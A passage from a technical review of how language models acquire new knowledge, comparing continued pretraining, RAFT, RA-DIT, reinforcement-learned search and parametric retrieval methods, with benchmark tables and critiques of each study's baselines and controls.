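The combination wins all six comparisons. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so its two margins are well within the noise, but the LongHealth margins are two to three standard errors. These results are better evidence for combining the methods than EntiGraph's single comparison, particularly because training alone beats retrieval in five of the six rows.

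These results don't include closed-book scores for the untreated models, so the interactions can't be calculated exactly. But retrieval added only 1.5 points to the trained Llama on QuALITY, compared with 20.86 for the similar untreated model in Yang's test, so the gains from training and retrieval almost certainly overlap there too.

Han and colleagues also ran something close to the unrelated-documents control, but only closed-book. They trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories mixed with questions about LongHealth's medical documents. This worked better than training on the stories alone, even though the medical questions contained nothing about the stories. As in the experiment on capitals, practice with one set of facts seems to have helped the model produce another. Questions about the stories worked best, so they probably also taught some of the facts.

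Their most compute-intensive run used a 70-billion-parameter model to write 700 million tokens and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They estimate the computation as $2MD + 6ND$, where $M$ and $N$ are the parameter counts of the generating model and the trained model, and $D$ is the number of tokens. This gives about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its full theoretical speed. The actual run would take longer, since chips rarely reach that speed and the formula omits the computation needed to read the source documents during generation. This much computation is practical for a fixed archive, but less so for documents that change every day.

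Larger models needed less generated text. From curves fitted to smaller runs, Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would need generated text 102 times as long as the source to match retrieval on QuALITY, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times. This trend fits poorly with ScienceMeter's suggestion that training brings diminishing returns in larger models.

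*Knowledge-Instruct* tested the combination with gold context. Two of its researchers, Ovadia and Brief, had also worked on the 2023 study in which training made retrieval less effective. This time, they had a model extract individual facts from the documents, paraphrase each one, and turn the results into replies to requests such as "Tell me a fact about" a named company. The test used MultiHop-RAG, a set of multi-hop questions about news articles. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

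| Training | Closed-book | Gold context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| Original text | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| Rephrased text | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| EntiGraph's method, pairs only | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 56.5 | 80.0 |

With the right articles in the prompt (gold context), Knowledge-Instruct added 9.3 points, while all three methods based on continued pretraining lowered the score. EntiGraph more than doubled the closed-book score but left the model 1.7 points worse with gold context. One likely reason is that continued pretraining disrupts the chat format an instruction-tuned model has learned. The researchers added a round of general instruction training to repair this, but it may not have fully worked. Knowledge-Instruct avoids the problem by training on instructions and replies throughout. On the larger Phi-4 model, Knowledge-Instruct added 5.6 points with gold context, and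 continued pretraining on plain or rephrased text raised the score by one or two points instead of lowering it.

Failed searches can't explain the 9.3-point gain. Familiarity with the articles may have helped the model connect them, or the training may have taught it a style of answer that the grading model preferred. The interaction is −24.8, so the gains from training and retrieval overlap heavily here as well.

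### Stronger training, tested without retrieval

Most other recent work on training doesn't test it in combination with retrieval. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as building a timeline or drawing an analogy, and then write new text using each one. On obscure questions drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.4 percent without further training, 15.9 percent after repeated training on the original pages, and 66.3 percent after training with Active Reading.

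The untreated model scored 65.9 with the right pages in its prompt, about the same as Active Reading. That score may understate the benefit of perfect retrieval, because the untreated model is a base model, which has had no instruction training and may use its prompt poorly. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6 with the same pages. On FinanceBench, Active Reading scored 26.8 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for the untreated 8B model given the correct context. Lin and colleagues chose to run only closed-book tests, so their results don't show what retrieval would have added to the trained model.

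Learning also got harder as the collection grew. Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia documents to training caused a large drop in scores on the original questions. A higher learning rate and much more general pretraining text recovered the loss.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading using seven fixed prompts for texts such as case studies, discussions and teacher-style explanations. The paper describes its method as complementary to retrieval, but its tests are closed-book. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours the better ones. Its tests cover both new facts and facts that replace ones the model has already learned, but they also leave out retrieval.

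*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the everyday problem of a model going out of date. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary web pages collected after each model's cutoff date, without rewriting the pages, and tested the models on questions based on daily news. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each possible answer, such as "true" or "false". On events after the cutoff, the score rose by an average of 0.043.

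It also rose by 0.027 on events before the cutoff, so new knowledge may account for only part of the improvement. Öncel and colleagues attribute the gain on earlier events mainly to repetition, since many of the "new" pages were fresh copies of old ones and the models trained on the same material again. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. Across all the training runs, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained, although some of those changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses on true-or-false questions. The main experiments don't include retrieval, so we can't tell from them whether retrieving current documents would have prevented those losses or made the gains unnecessary.

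## Training a model to read what it retrieves: RAFT and its successors

EntiGraph and the other methods described so far train a model to know more facts, and most of that benefit disappears once the model can look the facts up. Training can instead teach a model to use documents by finding the relevant passage among several, ignoring the rest and combining facts from different places. In the museum example, the first kind of training is meant to let the model name Ana Lindqvist from memory, and the second to let it find the director's name in a set of articles about museums. When Lindqvist leaves, the memorized name becomes wrong, but the reading skill should still work.

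*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the second way of combining fine-tuning with retrieval, which is to train the model to cite sources, acknowledge uncertainty and ignore irrelevant text. In practice, teaching a model to read is hard to separate from teaching it facts. EvoWiki's models trained on questions without passages, yet they did better with gold context afterwards. RAFT, a well-known method for training a model to read, also deliberately trains it to store some facts.

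### One RAFT training example

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare the usual methods to preparing for an exam. Plain retrieval is like taking an open-book exam without studying, and ordinary fine-tuning is like memorising the book and never practising with it open. RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) practises with the book open, in five steps:

1. Take a question and the document that contains its answer. A multi-hop question may need two documents.
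2. Add distractors, which are documents that don't help. Zhang and colleagues normally use four.
3. Give GPT-4 the question, the documents and the correct answer, and have it write out the reasoning, with word-for-word quotations from the relevant document.
4. In a share of the examples, remove the relevant document and leave only distractors.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question and the documents.

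The loss for an example that keeps its relevant document $d^*$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{reasoning, answer} \mid q, d^*, d_1, \dots, d_4)$$

where $q$ is the question and $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the distractors.

In one example, the question is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. One passage in the prompt links the family to the Oberoi Group, another gives the group's head office as Delhi, and a third describes a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta. The target text quotes the first two passages to connect the family to the group and the group to Delhi, then ends with "Delhi". The Jakarta passage is a good distractor because it also mentions a hotel company and a city, so a model that only looks for those could choose the wrong city.

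If step 4 removes the two Oberoi passages, the target answer is still Delhi, so the model can lower its loss only by memorising the answer, as Zhang and colleagues intend. As they describe the method, the quotations in the target text also stay the same, so the model is also trained to quote documents that aren't in its prompt. That seems undesirable in a system that is supposed to quote from its sources.

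The evidence for removing the relevant document from some training examples is mixed. Depending on the dataset, the best results came from keeping it in 40, 60 or 100 percent of the examples, so in one case removing it didn't help. The evidence for adding distractors is stronger. Adding some generally worked better than training with only the relevant document, though the best number varied from one on HotpotQA to three on Natural Questions.

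### Why the ordinary combination scored 4.41

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on five datasets. PubMed has yes-or-no questions about medical research, and HotpotQA has multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. The other three require working code that loads a suitable model from an online library (Hugging Face, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub). "Fine-tuning" below means training on each dataset's questions and answers, with no documents in the prompt.

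| | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| RAFT without the reasoning | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |
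| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |

RAFT beats the ordinary combination of fine-tuning and retrieval by about 31 points on HotpotQA and Hugging Face and 27 on TensorFlow Hub, but by only about 2 on PubMed and Torch Hub. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gap on PubMed to its yes-or-no format. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, fine-tuning without documents scores within a third of a point of RAFT, probably because a model can memorize the code for a fixed library.

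Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five datasets, by as much as 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. Lakatos and colleagues found the same failure in a model that had also been trained to answer without passages.

Poor reading can't explain how low Llama's HotpotQA score is. With retrieval but no added fine-tuning, Llama answered 0.03% of the questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 with retrieval answered 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama's score to its answering style. A chat model tends to answer the Oberoi question in a full sentence, which gets no credit if the scoring rule accepts only "Delhi".

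Fine-tuning on short answers should have fixed that, but the score rose only to 6.38 without documents and 4.41 with them. The training prompts contained no passages, so the model may have returned to its old style when given a prompt full of them. It may also have picked the wrong item from the text. Asked which screenwriter had written two films, the fine-tuned model answered "The Family Man", which is one of the films. Zhang and colleagues give only this example and don't count each type of error, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from format and how much from reading. Either way, much of the 31-point gap is due to the baseline's very poor performance.

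RAFT also trained on reasoning written by GPT-4, which the ordinary fine-tuning didn't use. Without this reasoning, RAFT scored 25.62 on HotpotQA, so about 21 points of its 31-point lead came from practising with documents and 10 from the reasoning. The reasoning added about 15 points on Hugging Face, 5 on PubMed and 4 on TensorFlow Hub, but lowered the score on Torch Hub by 1.6. Without the reasoning, RAFT beat the best ordinary method only on HotpotQA and Torch Hub.

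Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested RAFT on the same documents it had trained on. They report no closed-book score for the RAFT model and no control trained on unrelated documents, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from reading the retrieved documents and how much from facts learned in training.

### RA-DIT: training the reader and the search

A few months before RAFT, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, tried to train a general reader that would do better on tasks it hadn't practised. They used LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters and a collection of 399 million chunks from Wikipedia and the web. Their 20 training datasets included conversation, question answering, reading comprehension and summarisation. For most examples, they retrieved the three highest-ranked chunks and made three copies of the example, each with one chunk in the prompt and the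 same correct answer as the target. The model therefore practised reading useful chunks, and ignoring irrelevant ones and answering from its weights instead.

At test time, the system puts each of ten chunks in a separate prompt and combines the answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p_R(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, x)$$

Here $p_R$ is the weight the search system gives to chunk $c$ for question $x$, and the other factor is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after reading that chunk.

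One question asks for the 2016 population of the coastal town where Australia's Oxley Highway ends. The top retrieved chunk, with a weight of 0.25, is about a different road. The second, with a weight of 0.15, contains the answer, 45,698. A model with ordinary instruction tuning on the same datasets gave "I don't know" a probability of about 0.54 after the first chunk and the right answer 0.68 after the second. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.136 and 0.103, so the model answered "I don't know". The model trained with retrieved chunks guessed 10,000 after the first chunk, with a probability below 0.001, and gave the right answer 0.84 after the second, so the right answer easily scored highest.

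The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is a useful control, because both models trained on the same tasks and only one had retrieved chunks in its training prompts. These are average scores on six test tasks, all with the same untrained search system:

| LLaMA 65B | No chunks, no examples | Ten chunks, no examples | Ten chunks, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.6 | 44.3 | 56.6 |
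| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24.9 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Tuning with retrieved chunks | 29.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

With no examples in the prompt, tuning with retrieved chunks added 6.7 points when the model had documents, and ordinary tuning added about half as much. Tuning with retrieved chunks added more, 12.4 points, when the model had no documents and better reading couldn't help, so much of what the model learned was probably how to respond to the tasks. The last column supports this, since five worked examples in the prompt helped the untuned model more than either kind of tuning did, and neither kind added anything once the prompt included them. Soudani and colleagues similarly found that a better prompt could replace fine-tuning.

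RA-DIT also trains the search system, using the reader's own results. For each training question, the researchers measure the probability that LLaMA gives to the right answer after reading each chunk, then train the search system to give more weight to the chunks that raise it:

$$\text{target weight of } c = \frac{\exp(p(y \mid c, x)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(p(y \mid c', x)/\tau)}$$

With their setting of $\tau = 0.01$, small differences in probability produce large differences in target weight. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 with one chunk and 0.59 with another, the chunks' target weights are 73 and 27 percent. A third chunk at 0.10 gets almost nothing. Training changes only the part of the search system that computes embeddings for questions, so the stored embeddings of all 399 million chunks stay valid and a developer can add new documents without retraining.

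Training both parts raised the average score over ten tests from 43.1 to 50.5 with no examples in the prompt, and from 52.7 to 55.2 with five examples. None of the ten tests was among the training datasets, so the improvement carries over to new tasks, although the document collection stayed the same.

Fajardo, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *FedRAG*, ran a miniature version to demonstrate a software library. They trained only the reader, a compressed Llama 2 7B, and tested it with retrieval before and after training on 100 multiple-choice questions about global facts. The untrained system scored 17 and 27 percent in two runs, and the trained one scored 27 and 34, so the average rose 8.5 points, from 22.0 to 30.5. However, the untrained system's score varied by 10 points between runs because the model chose its words partly at random. Its average was also below the 25 percent expected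 from guessing, so training may only have taught it to answer in a valid form. The test shows that the software works, but it adds very little evidence about training a reader.

### Learning when and what to search

RAFT and RA-DIT run one search per question, but a multi-hop question may need a second search that uses a name found by the first. A developer can prompt a model to search repeatedly, and since 2025 several groups have trained models to do so with reinforcement learning.

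*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model reason in writing and issue a query whenever it lacks information. The system runs the search and pastes in the top three passages, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a turn limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely, without using any examples of good queries. *ReSearch* (2025) similarly trains models to search without example reasoning to imitate.

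Search-R1 leaves the retrieved passages out of the training loss. The model therefore learns from its own reasoning, queries and answers, rather than learning to predict the documents' text as it would in continued pretraining. Leaving the passages out raised the average score from 34.3 to 43.1 percent.

Jin and colleagues trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on those two datasets and five others. The averages below, calculated from their published scores for Qwen2.5-7B, are given separately for the two groups of datasets. The two rows for untrained search show results from different ways of prompting the model to search as it reasons.

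| | The two training datasets | The five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No search, untrained | 15.9 | 19.0 |
| No search, supervised fine-tuning | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| No search, reinforcement learning | 25.4 | 27.9 |
| One search with the question itself, untrained | 32.4 | 29.6 |
| Untrained search, Search-o1 | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| Untrained search, IRCoT | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| Trained search, Search-R1 | 38.2 | 38.7 |

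Training made a large difference to searching. The same model scored 14 to 21 points higher with trained search than with untrained search. But untrained search is a weak baseline, because at this size it did worse than simply searching once with the user's question. Compared with that simpler method, Search-R1 gained 6 points on the training datasets and 9 on the others. A second version, which started from the Qwen model without instruction tuning, did better still, at 45.7 and 42.1. (With one search, the untrained model scored 29.9 on HotpotQA alone, another sign of how unusual RAFT's baselines were.)

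Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the score by 11 points on the datasets used for training and slightly lowered it on the others. Search-R1's gain didn't shrink on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that it hadn't mainly stored answers.

Averaged over all seven datasets, the gains from training and retrieval also come close to adding up. The untrained model scored 18.1 with no search and 30.4 with one search, while reinforcement learning scored 27.1 without search and 38.5 with it:

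$$38.5 - 27.1 - 30.4 + 18.1 = -0.9$$

This is only a rough estimate of the interaction, because the models in the two conditions were trained differently, but it is far from EntiGraph's −14.48. Documents become redundant when a model has learned their contents, but not when it has learned to search better. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same calculation gives −3.5.

In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) add a stage in which the model learns from its own best attempts. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model tries each question five times. They pick the correct attempt that used the fewest searches and show its queries, in order, to a frozen copy of the model. They then train the model, which doesn't see those queries, to match the copy's next-token probabilities.

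In one example, the question is when the father of Alexander of Masovia, a medieval prince, died. After the first round, the model searched for Alexander, received a passage naming his father as Siemowit IV, then searched for Alexander's death and gave that date. The final model also searched twice, but the second time for Siemowit.

Search-E1 averaged 44.0 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and 48.2 with Qwen2.5-7B. Liang and colleagues didn't test untrained search, but Jin and colleagues did, with the same models and seven datasets, and also with Wikipedia from 2018. Their best results with untrained search were 25.5 and 23.9, and a single plain search gave 27.0 and 30.4. Search-E1's added stage accounts for only a small part of the difference. In Liang and colleagues' runs, the 3B model reached 42.6 with reinforcement learning alone, and training it for as many steps as Search-E1 didn't raise the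 score above 42.7.

The results depended on what the frozen copy saw. When Liang and colleagues showed it the whole successful attempt, including the passages and the answer, the average fell to 42.0, below that of reinforcement learning alone, and the trained model searched 1.38 times per question instead of 2.12. A copy that already has the answer in its prompt gives little probability to searching, and the model learned to imitate that, even though the training was meant to teach it to search.

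### If the documents change after training

A trained reader or searcher will probably keep its advantage when the documents change, because quoting the relevant passage, ignoring a distractor and putting Siemowit's name in the second query work whatever the documents contain. Search-R1 doesn't train on the retrieved text, and its gains extend to datasets it wasn't trained on. RAFT is the least certain case, because removing the relevant document from some training examples teaches the model to rely on answers that may later become wrong.

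The decision about when to search is also more fragile than the ability to read. A model learns during training which questions it can answer from memory. If the museum later changes its director, a model that has learned to answer that question without searching will keep giving the old name. Search-R1's models searched more as training went on, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Search habits learned with one search engine may also not suit another. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a poor engine during training can lead a model to rely too much on its memory or to issue extra queries, while a good one encourages fewer searches.

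Most of the tests so far don't settle the matter. In *RA-DIT*, replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2021 copy raised scores on two sets of questions about relations between entities from 51.3 to 65.2 and from 59.8 to 73.3. Lin, Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing the documents is enough to update the system, but they tested LLaMA without RA-DIT's fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and found that Search-E1 kept its lead over reinforcement learning alone, but they used Google in training as well as in testing.

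Two of the early studies gave a trained reader newer documents. *Atlas* and the stale model in *StreamingQA* were trained to read documents using only older questions. Both could still use documents from 2020 to answer questions about that year, so the skill carries over to new documents. Neither study included a reader without that training, so they don't show how much of the advantage from training remains on newer documents.

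Standard question sets can't show it either. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) points out that models with more recent training data can answer more of the questions in older tests from memory, which makes those tests less useful for measuring search.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) comes closer to the test that is needed. It has one batch of questions about facts that changed between September and December 2021, which were probably in many models' training data, and another about facts that changed between May and August 2025, after the models' cutoff dates. It tests plain retrieval, the untrained Search-o1 and the trained Search-R1, each with at most three retrieved passages. Both batches are newer than the 2018 Wikipedia that Jin and colleagues used for training. If Search-R1 has learned a general skill, its lead over Search-o1 should be about as large on the 2025 facts as on the 2021 ones. But the batches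 contain different questions, so a change in the lead could also come from a difference in difficulty. An experiment could avoid this problem by asking the same questions with an old and a new copy of the documents, as *Atlas* did, and including an untrained model for comparison.

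## Retrieving trained adapters together with text: Parametric RAG

All the training described so far produces one changed model that answers every question. Parametric RAG instead trains a small LoRA adapter for each document. For each question, the system retrieves the relevant documents and attaches only their adapters to the model. It can also put the documents' text in the prompt as usual. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that adapters and text together usually beat either alone. Later tests support this, but they also suggest that the adapters contribute very little knowledge in small models.

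### From a passage to an adapter

Su and colleagues prepare each Wikipedia passage before any question arrives:

1. The model rewrites the passage once in different words and writes three questions about it, with answers.
2. A program joins the passage, a question and its answer into a single training text.
3. Training runs through these texts once, predicting every token, and changes only a rank-2 adapter in the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store most of their facts.

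This produces new text only about twice as long as the passage, compared with 350 times for EntiGraph. When a question arrives, BM25 selects three passages, and the system adds their adapters to the original weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{3} A_j B_j^{\top}$$

Here $A_j B_j^{\top}$ is the adapter for passage $j$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. After answering, the system goes back to $W$. For the question about where the museum's director went to school, the three adapters would ideally include those for the appointment notice and Lindqvist's biography.

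A single fine-tuned model applies the changes from all its documents to every answer, and later updates can overwrite earlier ones. Parametric RAG applies only three updates at a time, and none is permanent. If Lindqvist resigns, the developer can replace the old article and its adapter together, so the adapter doesn't contradict the new text.

### Adapters, text or both

The original comparison used 300 questions from each of four datasets, PopQA and three that consist mainly of multi-hop questions. These are the F1 scores:

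| | Text | Adapters | Both | Both, minus the better single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.20 | 27.64 | 32.37 | +4.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HotpotQA | 26.71 | 19.99 | 26.89 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PopQA | 18.39 | 22.05 | 29.61 | +7.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ComplexWebQuestions | 37.26 | 34.82 | 41.01 | +3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 24.31 | 30.25 | 26.27 | −3.98 |
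| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 20.73 | 21.65 | 29.42 | +7.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, PopQA | 9.99 | 18.85 | 22.61 | +3.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ComplexWebQuestions | 28.23 | 32.80 | 34.95 | +2.15 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.72 | 39.32 | 42.58 | +3.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 22.77 | 35.63 | 45.59 | +9.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 16.13 | 24.13 | 30.59 | +6.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, ComplexWebQuestions | 35.45 | 45.41 | 47.28 | +1.87 |

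The combination wins 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its average lead over the better single method is largest for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 5.4 points, so there is no sign that the gain disappears as models grow up to that size.

The text-only scores look too low, though. With the same passages in the prompt, the 8B model averages 27.0 and the 1B model 26.9, and a model eight times as large should do better. The likely reason is that F1 penalises long answers. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. With text in the prompt, the model answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored 33, while with an adapter it answered "her nose" and scored 100.

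They repeated the comparison, using another model to judge whether each answer was correct, and added the missing untreated condition. They also built a test from 300 news articles published in 2025, after the models' cutoff dates, and supplied the gold context for its questions both as text and as adapters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with interactions calculated from the published scores.

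| | Neither | Adapters | Text | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets, Llama 1B | 21.96 | 25.56 | 28.03 | 30.60 | −1.03 |
| Original datasets, Qwen 1.5B | 17.93 | 20.16 | 24.10 | 27.10 | +0.77 |
| Original datasets, Qwen 7B | 27.86 | 33.26 | 31.33 | 34.43 | −2.30 |
| 2025 news, Llama 1B | 8.50 | 13.50 | 64.16 | 71.16 | +2.00 |
| 2025 news, Qwen 1.5B | 7.16 | 9.16 | 64.00 | 70.33 | +4.33 |
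| 2025 news, Qwen 7B | 15.83 | 20.33 | 69.83 | 77.16 | +2.83 |

The combination is still best in every row, but adapters alone now beat text alone only for the 7B model on the original datasets. On the news questions, adapters add 2 to 5 points to the untreated score, while text adds more than 50, so the text is essential for new facts. Adding adapters to the text gains another 6 to 7 points. The interactions are small given standard errors of about 3 points, so the two gains may be additive.

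### New facts or practice at answering?

The adapters store few usable facts, yet they improve answers even when the right passage is already in the prompt. Their training texts put a passage before each question, much as a retrieval prompt does, so the model may mainly be learning to read a passage and answer briefly. A result in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* hints at this. When Su and colleagues started the adapters from weights trained on 600 questions from the datasets' training sets, 11 of 12 adapter-only scores rose, and the average gain was 6.7 points.

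Tang and colleagues tested the idea with a control similar to the unrelated-documents one described earlier. They trained one general adapter on 400 examples drawn from many passages, then used it with gold context on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. For the two small models, document adapters added an average of 9.3 points to text alone, but only 0.8 points when both conditions included the general adapter. For the 7B model, the gain fell only from 10.2 points to 8.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from knowledge of the documents, but their results support this only for the 7B model. The general adapter's training examples may also have included some of the tested passages, which would make the control too strict.

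A second result supports the same conclusion for small models. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stored adapters with a small network that converts any document into an adapter when needed. This cut storage for Qwen 1.5B from 18.66 gigabytes to 7.71 megabytes, and Tan and colleagues also found that adapters and text together worked best. But when Tang and colleagues examined the generated adapters, they found them almost the same regardless of the document's content. Without text, the adapters were no better than using neither adapters nor text on the 2025 news. With text, they still raised Qwen 1.5B's score from 64.0 to 69.5 percent, nearly as much as separately trained adapters did.

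*FCPRAG* (2026), a later variant, mixes in training examples that leave out the passage, so that the adapter has to store its contents.

### When merged adapters interfere

Wikipedia passages are short, and the models had probably seen most of them before. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) tested longer and less familiar documents, including fictional patient records, company filings and technical support notes. Qwen3-8B averaged 24.9 over five datasets with neither the adapter nor the document, 64.5 with only the right document's adapter attached, and 73.6 with the document in its prompt.

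Merging adapters sharply reduced accuracy. On questions about company filings, accuracy fell from 34.5 percent with the top search result's adapter to 4.9 percent with the top three merged, barely above the unmodified model's 2.9 percent. On technical support questions, it fell from 57.4 to 23.5 percent. A single adapter trained on all the documents together scored 13.0 and 40.0 percent on the same tests, so training adapters separately doesn't guarantee less interference. Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the adapters instead of adding them, which weakens each one, but other ways of merging didn't help much. They didn't test merged adapters together with text.

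Adapters are trained separately, but once merged they all act on the same tokens. Each adapter learns both what its document contains and how to answer questions, so merging three adapters applies the question-answering training three times. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes training one shared adapter for the task and then a separate adapter for each document's facts, so that the system applies the task part only once.

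### What the adapters cost

Su and colleagues estimate that each passage's adapter takes up 4.72 megabytes for Llama 3 8B. Their formula counts two feed-forward matrices per layer, but Llama has three, which brings the figure to about 7.1 megabytes, or about 7 terabytes for a million passages. They suggest keeping adapters only for the documents users request most.

Preparing a passage takes about as much computation as processing text 12 times its length. Using adapters without text shortens prompts, which can save that much computation after roughly four questions per stored passage if each question would otherwise need three passages. Combining adapters with text brings no such saving, because the text stays in the prompt.

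On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 8B model took 3.03 seconds per question with text, 2.66 with adapters and 3.40 with both, including 0.32 seconds to merge and load the adapters. Tang and colleagues warn that constantly swapping adapters in a busy service can make even the adapter-only version slower than ordinary retrieval.

### Retrievable Gradients: storing one training step per document

Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, store something simpler than a trained adapter. A gradient records how the loss on a text would change with a small change to each weight, and a training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Their method, ReGrad, computes one gradient per document in advance. At question time it fetches three and takes a single temporary step:

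$$\theta_q = \theta^* - \alpha^* \odot \sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a shared starting adapter, $g_i$ is the gradient for document $i$, and $\alpha^*$ sets the step sizes. All the gradients are computed at $\theta^*$, so adding them gives exactly the same step as training on the three documents together, which isn't true of adding separately trained adapters.

An ordinary gradient mostly helps a model reproduce a document's wording, and applying such gradients directly gave worse answers than using no documents. ReGrad therefore first adjusts $\theta^*$ and $\alpha^*$ until a gradient step on some documents improves answers to questions about them.

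The table gives average scores over nine tests on Wikipedia, law and medicine. The "fine-tuned" models were trained on questions from the same datasets, so they are a fairer comparison than models without that training.

| | Fine-tuned, no documents | Fine-tuned, text | Gradients | Gradients and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 51.35 | 53.46 | 59.24 | 63.39 |
| Llama 3B | 53.47 | 57.34 | 61.94 | 66.03 |
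| Llama 8B | 58.79 | 61.34 | 64.36 | 67.26 |

Combining gradients with text scored best at every model size, though its lead over the fine-tuned model with text shrank from 9.9 points to 5.9 as the model grew. Adding text to the gradients raised scores by 4.2 points for the smallest model and 2.9 for the largest. For the 8B model, text helped on seven of the nine tests, most of all on HotpotQA (9.0 points). Random gradients helped only slightly, so most of ReGrad's benefit depends on the particular documents. In the same comparison, the original Parametric RAG's adapters alone averaged 49.9 for the 8B model, slightly below the untreated model's 50.3.

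*Retrievable Gradients* also tests whether updates to a single model interfere as they accumulate. Continued pretraining with an adapter averaged 30.7 on three datasets after 2,500 documents and 31.9 after 7,500, then dropped to 27.8 after 10,000. ReGrad's average rose steadily from 37.7 to 44.1, because a larger store was more likely to contain the documents each question needed. But retrieving too many gradients for one question lowered ReGrad's scores. Its preparation also doesn't transfer well between fields. With a starting point prepared on general questions, the 3B model scored 45.5 on medical questions, compared with 59.7 without any documents.

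### RING: recalling the passage instead of searching for it

*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) removes the external search. It gives each layer a second feed-forward block, which learns the new documents while the original block stays fixed. A router chooses between the two blocks for each token. Further training, including reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it.

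The test used about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025, after the Qwen3 models' training data ended. These are the scores in percent correct:

| | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 6.75 | 7.15 | 7.26 | 7.73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.92 | 27.06 | 28.78 | 31.83 |
| Retrieval, best single passage | 33.83 | 35.28 | 31.80 | 33.26 |
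| Retrieval, three reranked passages | 39.51 | 41.05 | 38.26 | 39.82 |
| RING | 35.08 | 32.36 | 41.19 | 37.92 |

RING trails the best retrieval system with the 8B model, but with the 14B model it is ahead in English and only 1.9 points behind in Chinese. RING had an advantage in this comparison because its training included more than 500,000 examples for practising recall and answering, while the retrieval systems used an untrained reader. Xu and colleagues didn't test RING with retrieved text, so the results don't show whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

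RING's speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. With the 8B model in English, it produces its first token after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 for the best retrieval system. But RING writes out the recalled passage before it starts the answer, and at 50 tokens a second, a 200-token passage would take another four seconds.

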